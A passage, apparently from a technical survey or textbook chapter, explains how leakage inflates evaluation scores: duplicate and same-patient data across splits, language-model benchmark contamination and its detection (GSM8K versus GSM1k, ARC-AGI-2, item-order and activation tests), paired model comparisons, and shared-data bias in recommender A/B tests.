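The 0.833 figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on new speakers. AphasiaBank recorded most speakers more than once, and across the 20 runs, 89.2% of the human test transcripts came from someone who also had a transcript in the training set.

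### Removing copies and near copies

The simplest remedy is to deduplicate the texts, keeping one copy of each before splitting. This can also expose labeling errors. Four of the Cinderella transcripts appeared twice, labeled once as control speech and once as anomic aphasia, and the researchers dropped both copies of each from their other analyses.

Deduplication also changes how often each question appears in the data. That is desirable if the copies were filed by mistake, but many customers may send a support chatbot the same question, just as many people sent Chatbot Arena the same prompts. If the score should reflect how often each question occurs, the company can keep the copies and put all copies of a question on the same side of the split.

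Exact matching misses a copy with a single changed character. A near-duplicate search therefore measures how similar two texts are and treats them as copies above some threshold. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity of two sets,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of elements they share divided by the number of elements in either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search in which the elements are all the strings of seven consecutive characters in a text. The threshold is 0.95 for two training texts, but 0.80 if either belongs to an evaluation, so that the search catches more possible leaks.

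Suppose a question has 100 characters and its 94 seven-character strings are all different. Changing one letter in the middle alters seven of them, so the two versions share 87 of their 101 distinct strings, a similarity of 0.86. The search would catch this copy at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. Two changes far apart reduce the similarity to 0.74, which is below both thresholds. If the original question appears inside a document of 10,000 characters, the similarity is under 0.01. The report on Beam warns about such embedded questions, and about paraphrases and translations. Comparing the test set with the training set also can't find items that were in a model's pretraining data.

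A threshold that is too loose can flag texts or images that merely look alike. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, checked public collections of brain scans for copies. They first tried a common image-matching method on chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images. They then correlated the pixels of each pair of images, with a threshold of 0.98. This flagged none of the X-rays, so they had reason to trust it when it found near copies in the training set for 460 of the 1,600 test images in the most widely used brain collection.

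Copying can be far more common than in the aphasia study. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) compared the code surrounding each of the 97,479 samples in SecretBench, a dataset for training programs to find passwords and other secrets in source code. In 67,523 samples (69%), this code was an exact copy of another sample's, and these samples contained only 6,837 different pieces of code. That is about ten copies of each on average, so a copy in the test set is almost certain to have an exact match in the training set.

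They then trained several models on part of the dataset and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. A random forest scored 0.89 on the original data and 0.77 after they removed exact copies. It scored 0.65 when they tested it only on code with no exact or near copy anywhere in the data. GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fell less, from 0.97 to 0.92 and then 0.90. As in the aphasia study, the copies may not explain the whole drop. Removing exact copies also shrank the dataset by more than half, leaving less to train on, and code that nobody copied may be harder to classify.

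### Splitting by speaker or patient

Deduplication doesn't help with related units that differ, such as two recordings of one voice. A grouped split keeps these units on the same side by randomly assigning whole speakers, patients, authors or sources.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the difference this makes on 3,064 brain images from 233 patients. They found no exact duplicates. They divided the images into five parts in two ways, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. One division kept each patient's images together, and the other shuffled individual images, which spread 224 of the patients over more than one part. The two divisions had matching numbers of images of each tumour type in every part, so a balance check on size and tumour type could not distinguish them.

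All four models scored higher when patients could be on both sides of the split, gaining 3.2 to 4.6 points in balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the three tumour types). One model rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, eliminating about 70% of its errors.

Li and Oluwadare also kept the test images fixed and replaced some training images with either other images of the test patients or images of different patients with the same type of tumour. In four such comparisons, using the test patients' own images raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 points, but only one gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The models might have recognised the patients, or something that a patient's images share, such as the scanner or the tumour's location.

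Deduplicating a test set can therefore give false reassurance. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 near copies from the brain collection's test set, the average balanced accuracy of nine models rose by less than one point. But 192 of the 201 test images they could trace to a patient came from someone with another image in the training set.

The effect can be much larger if each person has only one label. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, trained models to detect depression from short segments of recorded interviews. They tested every model on the same 714 segments from 38 people. One training set had 5,117 segments from other people. The other was the same size, but 714 of its segments came from other parts of the test speakers' interviews.

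A fine-tuned speech model scored 58.7% with the first training set and 97.7% with the second. Each person's label stayed the same throughout the interview, so a model could get the answer by recognising the voice. This model's internal features identified the speaker 91% of the time. Another model, which identified 8% of speakers, scored only five points higher with the second training set. Even 58.7% is unimpressive, because calling everyone healthy would have been right for 70% of the people in the dataset.

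### When the better split fails the check

A grouped split varies more by chance because it shuffles fewer units. Suppose the support-chatbot company's 400 questions came from 40 customers who asked ten each, and ten of those customers write in German. The company randomly assigns 20 customers to the test set, and seven of them happen to write in German. The test set then has 70 German questions and the training set has 30. A chi-square test on the questions gives a statistic of 21.3 and a p-value of about four in a million, so this random split fails even at Microsoft's strict threshold.

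But the company shuffled customers, and 27% of such shuffles produce an imbalance at least this large, so the correct p-value is 0.27. If the company had shuffled individual questions, the check would probably have passed, but nearly every test question would have come from a customer who also had questions in the training set.

This matters even when the groups are small. *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies* (Hansen and Bowers, 2008) re-examined an experiment that randomly chose households to receive telephone reminders to vote. No household had more than two voters. For one measure of age, a test that treated the 31,000 voters as independent gave a p-value of 0.06, while reshuffling whole households a million times gave 0.31.

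Testing at the right level corrects the p-value but leaves the test set imbalanced. If the model is 40 points less accurate in German, having 35% German questions in the test set instead of 25% lowers its score by 4 points. The company could prevent the imbalance by stratifying its customers by language. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) uses a similar method to keep each participant on one side of the split while giving every group a similar share of depressed people.

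Max Little, a mathematician, raises a more basic objection in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a debate about medical data. He took one measurement from a set of Parkinson's voice recordings and compared each person's values with everyone else's. The distributions differed significantly for every person. Holding out a whole person therefore always gives the test data a different distribution from the training data, and a model may do badly because the training set lacks the patterns it needs.

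This is a drawback, but the same difference would arise with a new patient. If the patients in a study are a random sample of those the model will serve, then patients are identically distributed even though their individual recordings are not. The score on held-out patients is then relevant, although it will be imprecise if there are only a few of them. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, recommends trying both kinds of split, since splitting individual samples overestimates performance and splitting whole animals underestimates it. Little, too, suggests comparing the two scores, because a large gap may mean that the model is relying on identity.

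### Which new cases the score should cover

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the test set should relate to the training set in the same way that future patients will. A model used for first diagnoses will see patients who weren't in its training data, so the data should be split by patient. In their debate with Little, they point out that if the same people are in both sets, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length, because nose length helps identify the person.

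If a hospital wants to monitor existing patients, the model may use their earlier records. Each patient's records should then be split by time, with earlier ones in the training set and later ones in the test set. Shuffling the records would be wrong here too, because the model could use a patient's later diagnosis to predict an earlier one.

Yeh and colleagues describe their overlapping split as a simulation of repeated diagnosis, but each person in their data gave only one interview. The 97.7% therefore shows how well the model labels one part of an interview after training on another part of it. They would need interviews with the same people on different dates to test whether the model can detect that a patient has become depressed since the last visit.

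Sometimes no split can separate everything a developer wants to keep apart. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) evaluates an AI system that translates database code, using 1,833 pairs of original code and correct translation. In the first split, 72% of the test items had the same correct translation as an item outside the test set. Grouping pairs by translation reduced this to zero. But also grouping them by documentation topic would have linked 96% of the pairs into a single group, so related topics remained on both sides of the split.

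In the brain collection that Vangala and colleagues audited, all the images without a tumour came from one source and the tumour images came from others. A classifier given only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, could tell the two kinds apart with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. Splitting by source would stop a model from exploiting this, but holding out the source without tumours would leave no healthy brains in the training set. The developers would need healthy and tumour images from the same hospitals.

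## Grade-school arithmetic: a benchmark that models may have trained on

Suppose a language model can solve 70% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark unaided, and has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of them from its training data. It gets all the memorised problems right and 70% of the others, so it scores 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%. If an evaluator splits the benchmark at random, each half contains about the same share of memorised problems, and the model scores about 79% on both. No balance check can detect the memorisation, as with the help-forum questions in the support-chatbot example. A search for duplicates within the benchmark can't detect it either, because the copies are in the model's training data.

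In general, a model that solves a share $a$ of the problems unaided and has memorised a random share $m$ scores

$$a + m(1-a).$$

The gain, $m(1-a)$, is largest for weak models. If $m$ is 30%, a model that solves 20% of problems unaided gains 24 points, while one that solves 95% gains 1.5 points.

In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained the model Llama-2-7B on 660 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. A version without this training solved 21.9% of the test problems on average, and the version with it solved about 54%. The formula gives 61% for perfect memorisation of half the test, so the model probably didn't memorise every problem it trained on.

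They also tested methods for undoing the effect of exposure. One brought the average score back to within about 2 points of the unexposed model's, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Its success rates on individual problems were still off by 19 points on average.

### Writing new problems to match the old ones

An evaluator can measure exposure by comparing a model's score on the public problems with its score on problems it can't have trained on. The ideal comparison set is a random part of the benchmark that its developer never published. A random split is useful because exposure affects only the published part. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends setting aside a random, unpublished part when creating a new benchmark.

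GSM8K's test set was already public, so the data company Scale AI paid people to write a substitute, a set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

The new problems had to be as hard as those in GSM8K. Suppose a model that never trained on GSM8K solves 80% of short problems and 60% of long ones. If half of the GSM8K problems are long, it scores 70% on them. If 80% of the new problems are long, it scores 64% on those. The 6-point gap would look like the effect of training on GSM8K, but it would come entirely from the difference in difficulty. A balance check between the two sets is therefore essential.

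Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with a similar estimated number of solution steps, then wrote a new problem with that number of steps. They were not allowed to use language models. The requested step counts followed GSM8K's distribution. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a general quality audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make problems harder for language models, so the team removed another 170 to match GSM8K's distribution of answer sizes.

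Zhang and colleagues also checked the match by showing people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asking them to find the odd one out. People succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing (p ≈ 0.11). People found the two sets hard to tell apart, but a trained classifier might have done better, as blind classifiers did on the membership-inference datasets.

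They also gave 14 annotators 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that the GSM1k problems were no harder. But if the two sets of results are independent, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.8 problems, so people might solve anywhere from an eighth fewer GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in the same time to a quarter more.

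As a last check, they tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. The largest version of GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set, so its scores could hardly have revealed a difference in difficulty.

### Which models did worse on the new problems

These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
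|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

Zhang and colleagues found that almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families, regardless of size, scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k, a new test written to match it. The leading models of the time showed little or no difference between the two.

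Each gap has a standard error of up to about 2 points, because the two sets contain different problems. Of the 63 models in the main results, 17 did significantly worse on GSM1k at the two-sided 5% level and two did significantly better, where chance would produce about three significant gaps in all. Only three gaps survive Bonferroni's correction for 63 tests: those of Yi-6B-Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and a mathematics model called Math-Shepherd. (The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-tailed and need doubling.)

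The models' scores provide better evidence about difficulty than the 14 annotators do. Phi-2 and Llama-2-70B scored similarly on GSM8K (56.6% and 55.2%), but on GSM1k Phi-2 fell by 6.3 points and Llama-2-70B by only 0.8. If GSM1k were simply harder, both should have fallen by similar amounts.

A model with a small gap may still have trained on GSM8K. GPT-4o failed only about 7% of the new problems, so it had little to gain from memorising the old ones. With a margin of error of 2 points, its results are consistent with memorising up to about 30% of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models either trained on cleaner data or could solve new problems even if they had trained on the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

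### Is the gap due to memorisation?

To look for signs of memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems. They used the average log-probability per character, which allows comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently. Models that found the problems more probable tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract calls this figure r², but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself.)

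This is weak evidence of memorisation because a model can assign high probability to text it hasn't trained on, which is also a problem in membership inference. Subtracting each model's log-probability for GSM1k would have helped separate the two explanations.

Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had a gap of 7.2 points but gave GSM8K a relatively low probability. Its developers trained it with a reward model built on synthetic data. This training may have passed on information about the solutions without including the problems. The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high probability but had almost no gap. Their training data is public, and their developers found a very small number of GSM8K problems in it.

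Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose the model version that scores best on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, likewise says that the gaps do not distinguish exposure from other explanations.

### GSM8K and GSM1k today

GSM8K is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the leading models. The best already scored above 95% in June 2024, and *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that strong models can solve nearly every problem in MGSM, a multilingual set based on part of GSM8K.

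Researchers still use GSM8K to study smaller models, whose exposure to it seems to vary widely. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a memorisation score called CoDeC to four such models. The share of GSM8K problems with signs of memorisation ranged from 21% for Gemma-2-2B to 78% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. On a version with the same wording and numbers but redefined arithmetic operations, the share was 0% for every model. The paper attributes the difference to memorisation, but the solutions to the altered problems also follow unfamiliar rules, so the two versions differ in more than exposure.

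Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025. Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, now lists a test set with questions and answers, though its licence field is blank. Once developers can download the new problems, they can train models on them, so a small gap between a model's GSM8K and GSM1k scores could reflect exposure to both sets.

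### ARC-AGI-2: matching public and private puzzles

More recent benchmarks may include a private set from the start. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In the first version, the public puzzles turned out to be easier than the private ones, so nobody could reliably interpret a gap between scores on the two sets.

For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested the puzzles on people and calculated the share who solved each one. They then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human solve rates differed by at most one percentage point. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the models' developers.

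The assignment wasn't random, because puzzles that were already public stayed public and new ones were more likely to go to the private sets. The sets could therefore differ in ways that matter to AI systems but not to people. Only 2 to 10 people attempted each puzzle, so each puzzle's solve rate is a rough estimate.

Even when test sets are well matched, a score gap between them is less informative if the sets are small. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), each of the three sets has 120 puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a system that scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. The standard error of that difference is about 5.6 points, so the 3.2-point gap is not evidence of exposure. Restrictions on data retention also lowered the system's accuracy in the semi-private run.

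Scores can reveal information even about a private set, because entrants can change their programs and see whether the score rises. Four competitions used the same 100 private puzzles from the first version, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores.

The private set in the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is deliberately harder than the public set and different from it. This makes it a more demanding test of whether a system can handle new problems, but a lower private score no longer suggests that the system was exposed to the public problems.

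### Testing the order of the questions

Another way to look for exposure is to test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on this comparison, which requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely before publication. If they are, a model that never trained on the file should have no systematic tendency to assign the published order a higher probability.

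The simplest version is a permutation test that compares the log-probability of the whole file with those of shuffled copies. It needs many shuffles to reach a small p-value, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into consecutive blocks. For block $i$, they compute

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average } \log p(\text{shuffled order}),$$

then use a t-test to check whether the average $s_i$ is above zero. Difficult or unusual questions don't cause a false alarm, because each block contains the same questions in every order.

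Researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The block test found no significant evidence of the three sets that appeared once. For the seven that appeared at least ten times, every p-value was below one in ten billion. In a second experiment with fewer repeats, the test reliably detected only sets that appeared about four or more times.

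On GSM8K, the test gave p-values of 0.59 for Llama-2-7B and 0.51 for Mistral-7B. These results make it unlikely that either model trained on many copies of the file in its published order. They do little to rule out training on a single copy, or on the questions in a different order, as paraphrases or in worked solutions. Any of these could raise a model's GSM8K score.

The test can also give a false alarm if the published order isn't random, for example because the questions are numbered or duplicates are next to each other. To check for this, Oren and colleagues ran the test on models that couldn't have trained on the benchmark, and they excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged at least one of these models. They advise benchmark developers to shuffle the questions before publication, which guarantees exchangeability, and to say that they did.

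### Looking for exposure inside a model

Braun's *Excess Separability* tries to detect exposure from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question. A simple classifier called a probe learns to tell benchmark questions from reference questions that the model never trained on. If the probe succeeds, the model may represent familiar questions differently.

As in membership inference, a probe's success is weak evidence of exposure if a question's text alone reveals which set it came from, so the reference set must be exchangeable with the benchmark. Random halves of a single question set meet this condition exactly, and a careful imitation of the benchmark, such as GSM1k, may come close. Braun also reads the activations before the model reaches the answer. Otherwise, the probe could detect how well the model knows the answer, which is the effect of exposure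 that the test is supposed to explain.

In simulations, subtracting a text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's accuracy did not reliably correct for remaining differences in the text. This gap in accuracy is the "excess separability" in the paper's title. One version of the correction flagged unexposed models between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many text features the classifier used.

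Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Let $A_\ell$ be its accuracy at layer $\ell$, and let $A_\ell^{0}$ be the accuracy of a similar probe that separates two groups of reference questions. These groups differ in their text about as much as the benchmark and the reference set do, but the model trained on neither. The statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_\ell^{0}), \qquad \text{where } \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0.$$

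The weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, so the text-only accuracy, which is the same for every layer, cancels out. Subtracting $A_\ell^0$ removes changes across layers that come from differences in the text. In one simulation, this subtraction reduced the false-positive rate from 72% to 5%. A permutation test sets the threshold.

Braun then tried the method on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately exposed to test data. One had trained on 7 copies of part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and another on 50. Oren and colleagues had chosen that part at random, so the rest of PIQA was an exchangeable reference set. A text-only classifier scored between 0.508 and 0.515, close to guessing.

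One of the four tests gave a significant p-value, 0.0075, but for the model with only 7 copies. The permutation test treated the correction $A_\ell^0$ as known exactly. When Braun re-estimated it with different random groups, its contribution to $T$ varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as $T$ did under the permutation test. Accounting for this extra variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The item-order test, by contrast, detected the 50 copies with a p-value so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

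The method has therefore not yet detected exposure in a real model. It also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Braun plans to apply it to GSM8K and GSM1k but has not done so. The first step of that plan, a text-only classifier, would be useful by itself because it could be more sensitive to differences between the two sets than the annotators were.

### Comparing two models that share training data

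Evaluators often care more about which of two models is better than about their exact scores. Training on the test questions can distort this comparison even when both models did it. If both have memorised the same share $m$ of the questions, the gap between their scores shrinks by that share. If one trained on more of the questions than the other, the weaker model may score higher.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Without memorising any, both get the same 720 right, only A gets another 70 right, and only B gets another 40 right. The table shows the expected results if one or both also memorise a random 300 questions.

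| Exposure | A's score | B's score | Only A right | Only B right | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79.0% | 76.0% | 70 | 40 | 0.004 |
| Both, same 300 questions | 85.3% | 83.2% | 49 | 28 | 0.017 |
| B alone | 79.0% | 83.2% | 49 | 91 | 0.0004 |

The p-values come from a paired comparison, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got such a question right. The statistic is therefore the same one used to check for an even split of users, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ is the number of questions only the first model got right and $c$ is the number only the second got right.

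Pairing matters because models tend to find the same questions hard. For average scores $\bar A$ and $\bar B$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar A-\bar B) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar A) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\bar A,\bar B).$$

Treating the scores as independent leaves out the last term, which changes the p-value in the first row of the table from 0.004 to 0.11. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend paired comparisons for this reason. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds a correction for the number of comparisons.

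Pairing makes a comparison more precise but can't correct for unequal exposure. In the last row of the table, the paired comparison gives strong evidence for the wrong winner. Even equal exposure is likely to affect models differently in practice. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, another mathematics benchmark, and found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

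Real models also share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

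Models could make the same errors because they share training data, but also because a question has a tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and often attributes this to an attractive but incorrect choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests shared training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes. Correlated errors are a good reason to compare models question by question, but they don't establish that the models trained on the test.

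## Recommendation systems: two models under test that learn from each other's users

When a company tests two recommendation algorithms on live users, the test itself creates shared training data. A video site, for example, predicts what each user will watch, shows the most promising videos, records what the user does and retrains its algorithm on the record. To test a new algorithm against the current one, the site randomly splits its users between the two, but it usually keeps one log of everyone's clicks and retrains both algorithms on all of it. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) explains that pooling is appealing because a single log is simple to maintain and separate logs would leave each model with much less data.

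When both algorithms train on a pooled log, each one's performance depends partly on data from the other algorithm's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. It is a form of interference, so balance checks still pass because the counts and covariates match. Half of each algorithm's new training data may come from the other arm, whereas in the membership-inference experiments one text among a thousand hardly changed the model.

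### What the experiment should measure

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of all $N$ users' assignments, with 1 for the new algorithm and 0 for the old one. User $i$'s outcome, such as time spent watching, is $Y_i(\mathbf{z})$. It depends on the whole list because other users' clicks train the algorithm that serves user $i$. The site wants to know what would happen if it switched everyone over, which is the total treatment effect,

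$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Y_i(\mathbf{1}) - Y_i(\mathbf{0})\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that everyone has the new algorithm and $\mathbf{0}$ that everyone has the old one.

In an ordinary experiment, the analyst sees one of these two outcomes for each user, but here the analyst sees neither because both algorithms always have some users. Recruiting more users makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to $\tau$.

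### An explorer and a copier

Suppose a site has an old video that 10% of viewers click on and a new one that 20% would click on. One algorithm, the explorer, shows the video with the better record to 90% of its users and the other video to the rest. The second algorithm, the copier, always shows the video with the better record and never shows one without a record. Both retrain every night.

| | Day 1 | Days 2 to 10 | Average |
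|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer serves everyone | 11% | 19% | 18.2% |
| Copier serves everyone | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Explorer in the experiment | 11% | 19% | 18.2% |
| Copier in the experiment | 10% | 20% | 19.0% |

On its own, the copier would never find the new video, so the explorer is really 8.2 points better. In the experiment, the copier learns about the new video from the explorer's users on the first night. It then shows the video to everyone without exploring, and finishes 0.8 points ahead. With 50,000 users in each arm, that lead would have a p-value of about 0.001. The explorer leads on the first day and the two are level after the second, so running this experiment for longer moves the result further from the true difference.

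Jeunen found a similar reversal in a simulation with 11 items, whose click rates ranged from 5% to 15%. Several algorithms each made two million recommendations, and he repeated the simulation 20 times. With pooled data, the algorithms that explored least were among the best. When each algorithm learned only from its own data, the best was Thompson sampling, which shows each item with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best item. An algorithm that occasionally recommends at random rose from last place to second.

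### When the bias is large

Brennan and colleagues describe the bias with a simple model. Let $w_{ij}$ be how much user $j$'s behaviour informs the recommendations to user $i$, which is more if they have similar tastes. Let $\gamma_{ab}$ be the benefit to a user of algorithm $a$ from data produced by a user of algorithm $b$, and let $M$ be the number of items available. Then

$$Y_i(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{j} \gamma_{z_i z_j}\,w_{ij} + M\,\delta_{z_i} + \beta_{z_i},$$

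where $\beta$ is the algorithm's basic quality and $\delta$ is its gain from each extra item. If the site assigns half its users to each algorithm, the bias is approximately

$$\frac{W}{2}\bigl[(\gamma_{00}+\gamma_{10}) - (\gamma_{01}+\gamma_{11})\bigr],$$

where $W$ is the average total weight that a user's recommendations place on other users. The first bracket is the value of the old algorithm's data to both algorithms, and the second is the value of the new algorithm's data. The experiment therefore flatters whichever algorithm produces the less useful data.

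Suppose $W$ is 1, the old algorithm's data add 4 minutes of viewing per user, the new one's add 2, and the algorithms are otherwise equal. Switching everyone to the new algorithm would reduce viewing by 2 minutes per user. In the experiment, both algorithms learn from the same mixture of data and gain 3 minutes, so the measured difference is zero.

Brennan and colleagues studied the bias over time by simulating 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten new items in each of 100 periods. They compared four algorithms: random recommendations, perfect recommendations, and two common methods that rely on similarities between items or between users. In the worst cases, an ordinary experiment made the rate at which users took up recommendations look almost ten times as high as it was. The bias often shrank as an algorithm's share of the users grew, which suggests that the algorithm had been benefiting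 from the other one's exploration.

### Signs of the bias in live data

Brennan and colleagues also analysed an experiment on a global recommendation system with millions of users. The experimenters assigned whole countries to the treatment, which recommended more recently published content. If training data leaked between arms, control countries whose users had similar tastes to those in treated countries should also have started to see more recent content.

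They measured similarity by how much the countries' users had engaged with the same content before the experiment. Control countries that were more similar to treated countries showed a larger rise in consumption of recent content. Among treated countries, the correlation was close to zero.

The result for treated countries helps rule out the possibility that countries with widely shared tastes were simply drifting towards recent content, because the treated ones should probably then have shown the same pattern. Still, the analysis compares countries before and after the change, and overlap was not random. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is not fully rigorous. It supports the existence of leakage but doesn't show how much the leakage distorted the estimated effect.

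Test results at the game company Roblox may reflect a related bias. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in two tests but a positive one after each launch. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in testing. Zheng and Zhao argue that tests usually favour the current algorithm, because it has most of the users and so shapes most of the training data. But creators also redesigned their thumbnails after the launch, which would have improved results even without shared training data. In the example above, by contrast, the bias favours the copier, whether that is the old algorithm or the new one.

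### Separate training data

The most direct remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues call this a data-diverted experiment. In the example with two videos, the copier would never learn about the new video, and the experiment would give the correct result.

In most real systems, though, halving the data makes both models worse, and not necessarily by the same amount. In the example with viewing times, the old algorithm would gain 2 minutes from half its usual data and the new one would gain 1, so the experiment would show a loss of 1 minute instead of 2. The problem grows if the new algorithm has only a small share of the users. A site can avoid unequal training sets by giving both test arms the same number of users and leaving everyone else on the old algorithm, outside the analysis.

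*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) measured the drawbacks on a simulated video site. The site ranked long and short videos by combining two predictions: whether the user would finish the video and how long they would watch. The test compared two ways of weighting these predictions. Si ran the experiment 100 times, each time with 1.28 million users split evenly between the two arms. The table gives the results for watch time. The last column comes from 100 separate runs in which both arms used the same algorithm, so every significant difference was a false alarm.

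| Training data | Average error | Actual standard deviation | Reported standard error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −0.059 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 7% |
| No retraining | −0.047 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 6% |
| Separate | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 65% |
| Weighted | −0.005 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 9% |

Separate training removed most of the bias, but it made the results about five times as variable as the usual formula implied. That formula treats users as independent, but all users in an arm share one model, so if the model happens to learn something odd from its half of the data, the error affects everyone it serves. As a result, two identical algorithms trained on different users looked significantly different in 65% of runs, and in 94% of runs when the measure was the proportion of short videos shown.

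Stopping all retraining during the test avoids the extra variability but leaves most of the bias. Part of an algorithm's effect comes from what it learns from its own recommendations, and a test of frozen models can't measure that part.

Separate training is also expensive. Zheng and Zhao call it potentially prohibitive at scale, since a company running many tests at once would need a separate model and data pipeline for every arm. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (Guo, Naeff and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise, a two-phase test procedure for algorithms that explore on a short-video service at Meta. The arms share data only in the first phase.

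### Weighting the pooled data

Si's own method, the last row of the table, keeps the pooled log but gives each record a different weight for each algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict, from the features of a user and the recommended video, which arm produced the record. Its output, $e(x)$, is a propensity score.
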